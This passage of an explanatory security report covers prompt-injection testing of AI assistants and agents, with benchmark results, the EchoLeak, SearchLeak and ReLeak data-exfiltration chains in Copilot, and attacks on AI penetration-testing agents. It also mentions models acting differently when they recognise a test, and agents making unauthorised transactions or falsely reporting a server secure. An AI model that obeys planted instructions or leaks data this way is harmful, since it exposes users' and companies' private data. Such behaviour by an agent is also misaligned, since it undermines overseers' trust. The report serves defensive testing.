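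Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This may be partly because developers had spent more effort training models to resist their users than to distrust documents and web pages.

An AI judge made the first decision on each submission, and experts from government AI institutes could review appeals. Appeals probably corrected more wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones, since participants had no reason to appeal decisions that won them prizes.

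The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Because every attack had already worked on at least one model, these figures overstate what an average attacker could do in ten tries, but they are a fair guide to what someone with a good collection of known attacks could do.

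Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on the others. More capable models were not reliably more secure. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

### Where the newest models stand

Models have improved a great deal since then. Gray Snow now maintains a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from its more recent competitions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published results from it in September 2026. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the permitted number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

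| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | 27.0% |

The two companies used almost the same attacks, 1,804 in Anthropic's case and 1,810 in OpenAI's, but their safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection, but left on the filters that send some risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 23% of the runs listed under Fable 5.1. The rerouting made little difference, as attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

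The choice of attacks made more difference. The Decoder reported Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, based on an earlier version of the benchmark. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the rate rose to 4.8%.

Anthropic had Gray Swan test its models with Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also has probes, which are programs that inspect the material an agent reads and flag suspected injections.

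| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

On the coding scenarios of the fixed benchmark, attackers had a 0.3% chance of beating Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Shade beat it within 200 attempts in more than three quarters of Shade's own scenarios. Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 5 on the benchmark as a whole but worse against Shade. The scenarios were different, so the comparison is not exact, but a company choosing a coding agent could easily pick the wrong one if it looked only at the benchmark results.

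Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot train on the exact system they mean to attack, and that 200 attempts might get them noticed, so Shade's results may be worse than what most users will experience. But the results may also be too favourable to the newest models, because Gray Swan did not retrain Shade against them, as a determined attacker could.

OpenAI tests its models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts on this test, which puts the success rate at 0.21%, about one eighteenth of Sol's. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement between the same two models was only about threefold. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red,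 which may be why they improved more on OpenAI's own test.

How an agent interacts with the world also affects how well it resists attacks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Screen use was still the weakest area for Fable 5.1, with a 4.1% attack success rate after 15 attempts.

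Newer models continue this trend, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test covered, but was more likely to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved.

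Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a judge found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic has not published how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit did not measure prompt injection specifically, but testers still have good reason to make their scenarios look like ordinary work.

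### What people and programs find

In one part of their study, Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers on the same scenarios and defences. The competition participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because there were hundreds of them and only one program, and a single success by anyone was enough. Still, a team using only the program would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

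People are especially good at finding new kinds of attack. The winning approaches in Gray Swan's 2025 competition included imitating messages from the system's operator, imitating the model's own reasoning and pretending that a new session had begun. Each exploits an assumption about how the model distinguishes the parts of its input. Others could reuse these approaches with small changes, and one template worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

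Programs are better than people at trying many variations and measuring how often each one works. They can also repeat the whole test whenever Larkfield changes its system prompt, which would be tedious and expensive to do by hand. But they may soon run out of new approaches. In AI4I's tests, most successful attacks worked within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little.

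Human testers' lead over automated attacks may have narrowed since 2025, because attacking models keep improving. The best current methods combine the two. People discover new attacks in competitions, Gray Swan adds the most widely effective ones to its benchmark, and Shade uses what human testers have learned. A small company could do the same by running an automated tool first, then paying a specialist for a few days to look for the failures that matter most to it. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences, so that they spend their time beating the defences rather than working out what they are.

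### Success rates and harm

A common objection to these figures is that a success rate does not measure harm. An attack that makes Larkfield's assistant recite a poem counts the same as one that makes it reveal a customer's address. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but a model can break its developer's rules without giving anyone dangerous help.

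The objection is right about tests that count any broken rule as a successful attack, but it is much weaker when testers define success by the attack's consequences. Gray Swan's current benchmark counts irreversible harmful actions, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. It does not count an agent as having failed if the agent only repeats an attacker's words.

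OpenAI reports results by type of consequence for a related test of ordinary office work, in which the instructions were ambiguous but nobody attacked the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and GPT-6 Astra at 6.8%. With a policy telling them when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The policy also reduced Sol's rate of private data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%, but left Astra's almost unchanged (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). A single overall rate would have hidden this difference, which would matter more to a company whose agent handles medical records than to one that uses an agent only to order stationery.

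A company's chance of suffering a loss depends on how often attackers try, as well as on the success rate defined this way. AI4I argues that at millions of interactions a day, a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs, but the rate applies only to attacks, and most messages are not attacks. If Larkfield's assistant receives 10,000 messages a month, one in 1,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, the company can expect about one successful attack a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacker gets.

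The calculation is different for a product with many users. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes that AI agents summarise. At a success rate of 0.1%, one attempt would succeed on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But the attempts all use the same text, often against the same model, so the email may well fail everywhere or work in many inboxes at once.

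## Testing an AI application connected to ordinary software

A language model is one part of Larkfield's assistant. The model runs on a server, and application code controls what text enters its context and what happens to its replies. The assistant also reads stored documents, calls tools such as an order search, and acts with the permissions of an account. An attacker can use a flaw in any of these parts or combine several flaws.

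Testers start by listing the application's parts in what Harguess and Ward call an AI bill of materials. It covers the data sources, the model and its version, the environment the model runs in and the programs that connect to it. Testers may find a problem from the list alone, such as a library with known flaws or training data from a source nobody has checked.

### Which test finds which flaw

| Layer | Possible flaw at Larkfield | How testers find it |
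|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The server runs an outdated component | Network scan, then a penetration test |
| Application code | The order search does not check who is logged in | Web application test or code review |
| Model | The assistant obeys instructions in a customer's message | Repeated attacks through its inputs, with a judge |
| Stored documents | A supplier can edit text that the assistant reads | Review of who can write to each source, then planted test documents |
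| Tools | The mail tool accepts any recipient | Direct calls to the tool, without the model |
| Permissions | The assistant's account can open every folder | Logging in as that account and trying |

A network test alone would find the outdated component and perhaps the open folders. It would miss the model's weakness, because an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions still logs in with a valid password and uses its tools normally. Testing the model alone would expose that weakness but miss the outdated component, and it could not show whether a successful injection gives the attacker every customer's records or nothing.

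Microsoft's AI red team has found both kinds of flaw. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's experience from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. One target was an AI video-processing service that used an outdated component. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems, a long-known web flaw called server-side request forgery. No test of the model would have found this flaw, because it was in the component. The service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

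In another operation, the red team combined several weaknesses. It used prompt injections in a language rare in training data to learn the names of internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks on the whole system often work best. They present cases in which ordinary flaws mattered in AI products, but do not count how many operations depended on such flaws. Cathedral's agents also reached Anthropic's business data through other companies' software rather than through Claude.

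The same paper advises developers to assume that a model will produce arbitrary output whenever it receives untrusted input. This suggests a simple way to test tools and permissions. The tester takes the place of a model that an attacker fully controls, calls each tool with the most harmful request it might accept, and records which requests succeed. The results are as repeatable as those from testing any other program.

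### A hostile email at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield gives its sales staff an email assistant that can summarise an inbox, search the file server and send messages. The assistant runs all its searches under one account, which can open every shared folder.

An attacker emails a sales clerk. Most of the message is a routine question about delivery dates, but one paragraph is a request to send the list of customers' credit limits to an outside address. Before opening the message, the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the application adds the message to the model's context along with the clerk's request.

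The clerk asked only for a summary, but the model mistakes the attacker's paragraph for an instruction and requests a search for the credit list. The search tool finds the list in the accounts folder, which the clerk has no right to open, so the assistant's reading permissions are too wide. The model then calls the mail tool to send the file. The tool accepts any recipient without the clerk's approval, so the sending permissions are also too wide. The logs record a known account, a permitted search and a delivered email.

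Larkfield could filter incoming mail or use a more resistant model to make the model's mistake rarer, but a differently worded message might still succeed. Running each search with the clerk's own access rights would protect the credit list, but the assistant could still send out anything the clerk is allowed to read.

The repair that breaks the chain is in the mail tool. Ordinary software can hold every message to an outside address until the clerk has seen and approved the recipient and the attachment. The file then stays inside the company even if the model obeys the attacker. But the clerk may start approving messages without reading them, so Larkfield should also narrow the search rights to limit what a careless approval gives away.

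The testers can check the repair by calling the mail tool directly and trying to send a test file to an outside address. They then need to look for ways the assistant could leak data without sending an email.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details became public in June. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email, even if the victim had not opened the email or clicked on anything.

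*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an emailed attack on Copilot got past three safeguards. The first, a filter for prompt injections, missed the email because it read like a request to a human colleague. Copilot followed the request and put confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. The second, a filter meant to remove outside links, overlooked one way of writing them, and the victim's program then tried to load the image automatically. The third safeguard allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and this sent the data to the attacker.

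The model's mistake was following the instructions in the email. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web security controls, and a web tester could have examined them without using the model.

EchoLeak received a CVE number like any other software flaw. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy of the entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies it as command injection, an older category in which outside input becomes part of a command. The entry lists Copilot without a version number. Microsoft runs the service itself, so a customer's scanner would have had no version to look up.

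According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the severity of the EchoLeak vulnerability at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in commercial use. The extraction happened in a demonstration, however, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

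Reddy and Gujral propose marking text from outside senders so that the model does not follow instructions in it. This resembles spotlighting, which adaptive attacks usually beat. They also propose keeping outside emails out of any context that contains internal documents. This defence is stronger because it does not rely on the model to ignore malicious instructions, but it would sometimes cause Copilot to miss a relevant message.

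A company's own monitoring may not detect such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the traffic might not have appeared in the records of the victim's browser or company.

### Similar flaws in 2026

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its enterprise search. The attack required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the web address of a picture.

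Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such output into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, when the browser had already requested the picture. That request went to Bing, an approved site, and Bing's image search then sent a request to the attacker's address. This last step was server-side request forgery, as in the video service that Microsoft's red team had tested.

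Two of the three flaws were therefore familiar web flaws. Varonis writes that the attack needed all three, so fixing either web flaw would have stopped it without any change to the model. Varonis recommends sanitizing the output as it appears on the screen, and treating any approved site that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for leaking data.

Microsoft's official entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak as critical but scores it only 6.5 out of 10. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the score is lower because the victim has to click. A company that prioritizes repairs by score alone could easily underestimate a flaw that exposes a whole mailbox.

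Microsoft repaired another prompt-injection flaw in Copilot in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). On 3 December, Cato AI Labs published three attacks, called ReLeak, that again began with an email the victim did not need to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks sent data out through a picture's address, a link to a saved file, or program code, and that Microsoft had closed all three routes by 15 November.

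*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ReLeak in its headline as a campaign to steal data from victims, but Cato knew of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed a similar flaw.

These cases support that view to some extent. Microsoft closed each route, but researchers kept finding new ways to get instructions in and data out. However, the cases all concern one product that many researchers examine. They are not evidence that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, whose flaws may have attracted less attention.

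### What the OWASP AI Testing Guide asks for

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* sets out a method for testing an AI system layer by layer. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 of the guide to November 2025.

The guide starts with threat modelling, which means dividing the system into parts and working out how someone might attack each one. The tests then fall into four groups: application, model, infrastructure and data. *owasp-ai-testing*, an add-on by mastepanoski that lets AI agents run the tests, gives the total as 44.

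Practical DevSecOps, a training company, gives examples from two of the groups. Infrastructure tests check for tampered models from public download sites, ways to exhaust the system's computing resources, and plugins that exceed their limits. Data tests check for leaks of training data, leaks while the system is running, and bias in the dataset. Bias can harm people without any attacker, so the guide covers more than security. Larkfield should therefore specify which tests it wants instead of asking for "an OWASP test".

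According to the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP resource, testers should agree in advance which layers they will cover, how deeply and with how many test cases, and should report any gaps in coverage as findings. If Larkfield's testers examined the chat box but not the mail tool, their report would have to list the mail tool as untested.

Larkfield still has to decide which tests matter most. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards to how they could cause it. For Larkfield's email assistant, the file search and the mail tool would be among the first things to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise leaving out attacks that the model is too limited to understand. For example, a small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow encoded instructions.

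### The testing agent as a target

An AI penetration tester is also a model with tools, memory and permissions, and it reads text from machines that an attacker may already control. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) therefore treats the system under test as an untrusted source of information.

Suppose an intruder got into Larkfield's web server before the test and left a note for any AI agent. The intruder could claim that the payroll system is in scope, or that someone has already tested the upload form. If an agent believed the note, it might attack another company's system, leave a serious flaw out of its report, or even send the intruder the passwords it had collected. A hijacked testing agent can do more damage than a hijacked shop assistant because it has attack tools and the client's permission to use them.

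T Y and Nath group attackers by what they can influence. Some can tamper with the model's training. Others control text that reaches the agent during a test, including the target's replies, documents in the agent's knowledge library and entries in its memory. A third group interferes with the software around the model, for instance by forging tool output or sending false messages to helper agents. T Y and Nath consider attacks through the agent's context the most realistic for deployed agents. A false memory entry can be especially damaging because the agent may rely on it repeatedly.

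They then rated 20 testing frameworks. Fifteen were highly exposed to attacks through text they read during a test. These were 10 of the 11 frameworks with several agents and 5 of the 9 with one. Thirteen were highly exposed to attacks on their tools and commands. Incalmo's exposure was only medium in both cases, partly because its model requests tasks instead of writing commands.

T Y and Nath based these ratings on published descriptions of the frameworks and did not attack any of them. Some ratings are also hard to explain. T Y and Nath say that a framework's exposure to tampering with the model's training depends mainly on the model. AutoAttacker and HackingBuddyGPT both use GPT-4, but this exposure is rated medium for one and low for the other. The ratings are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing a framework.

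The proposed protections match the types of attack. Software can screen the text an agent reads, check where stored memories came from, verify messages between agents, and examine each tool request before it runs. But developers designed most existing protections for chatbots, and a filter that blocks anything resembling an attack would also block a penetration tester's normal work.

An authorised command can also look very similar to an unauthorised one. A scan of Larkfield's file server might differ from a scan of the payroll system by one number in the address. A filter that judges a command's meaning could easily miss the difference, but a program that compares the address with the agreed scope would catch it. This scope check therefore limits both the agent's own mistakes and what hostile text can make the agent do.

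The scope check would not stop every attack. T Y and Nath cite research in which tool calls that were each harmless added up to a harmful action. For example, an agent might read a password file, as the test allows, and later include its contents in a request to an approved website. Larkfield's testers should also restrict what data can leave the test environment. The scope check also would not catch a false report that a server is secure, so someone needs to compare the report with the log of what the agent tried.

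T Y and Nath note that no existing benchmark covers all these threats. A testing firm can still run a simple trial before it trusts an agent with a client's network. On a practice server, the firm could plant an instruction to create an empty file with an unusual name, then run the agent many times and count how often the file appears. The agent has no other reason to create that file, so each appearance means it followed the planted instruction.

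### Repair and retesting

Larkfield's developer can fix the upload form by changing the code that checks file types. The testers then repeat the attack and read the new code to confirm that the cause is gone. The result remains valid until someone changes that code or the software it depends on.

Larkfield cannot remove its assistant's tendency to obey hostile emails in the same way. It can only make the attack succeed less often or limit what a successful attack can do. A retest of the model has to include many attempts.

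Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which testers attack the system and developers repair it, repeating until it resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this approach for its Phi-3 models. A repair can create new weaknesses, so each round should include new attacks as well as the ones that worked before. The goal is to make an attack require more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

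They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, memory errors that were a major problem in the early 2000s and that developers have since largely contained. That may be too optimistic, because programmers can avoid most buffer overflows by using a language that prevents them, and prompt injection has no such reliable fix.

Different changes to an AI application call for different retests:

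- **A new model or system prompt** can change how the assistant responds to every known attack, so testers should repeat the attacks on the model. Larkfield rents its model and should ask the provider to announce new versions.
- **A new tool or wider permissions** can make an old weakness more serious even if the model behaves exactly as before. An injection that once made the assistant recite a poem might issue a refund after Larkfield adds a refund tool.
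- **A new source of documents** gives more people a way to put text in front of the model, so testers should check who can edit it and plant test instructions there.

Direct tests of the tools and permissions do not depend on the model. If the mail tool holds every outside message for approval, it will still do so after Larkfield switches models.

Retesting should also include related products. Before SearchLeak, Varonis had found that a link could pass instructions to the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported that flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the same technique worked in the enterprise search, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

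A report on an AI application should record the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, and the number of attempts and successes. Without these details, the next tester cannot tell whether a lower success rate comes from a repair or from some other change.

Customers of a hosted service like Copilot have less control over retesting. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer at once but left them with no update to install or inspect. Customers can still limit how much the assistant can read. The Next Web points out that if Copilot indexes fewer files, any future flaw will expose less.
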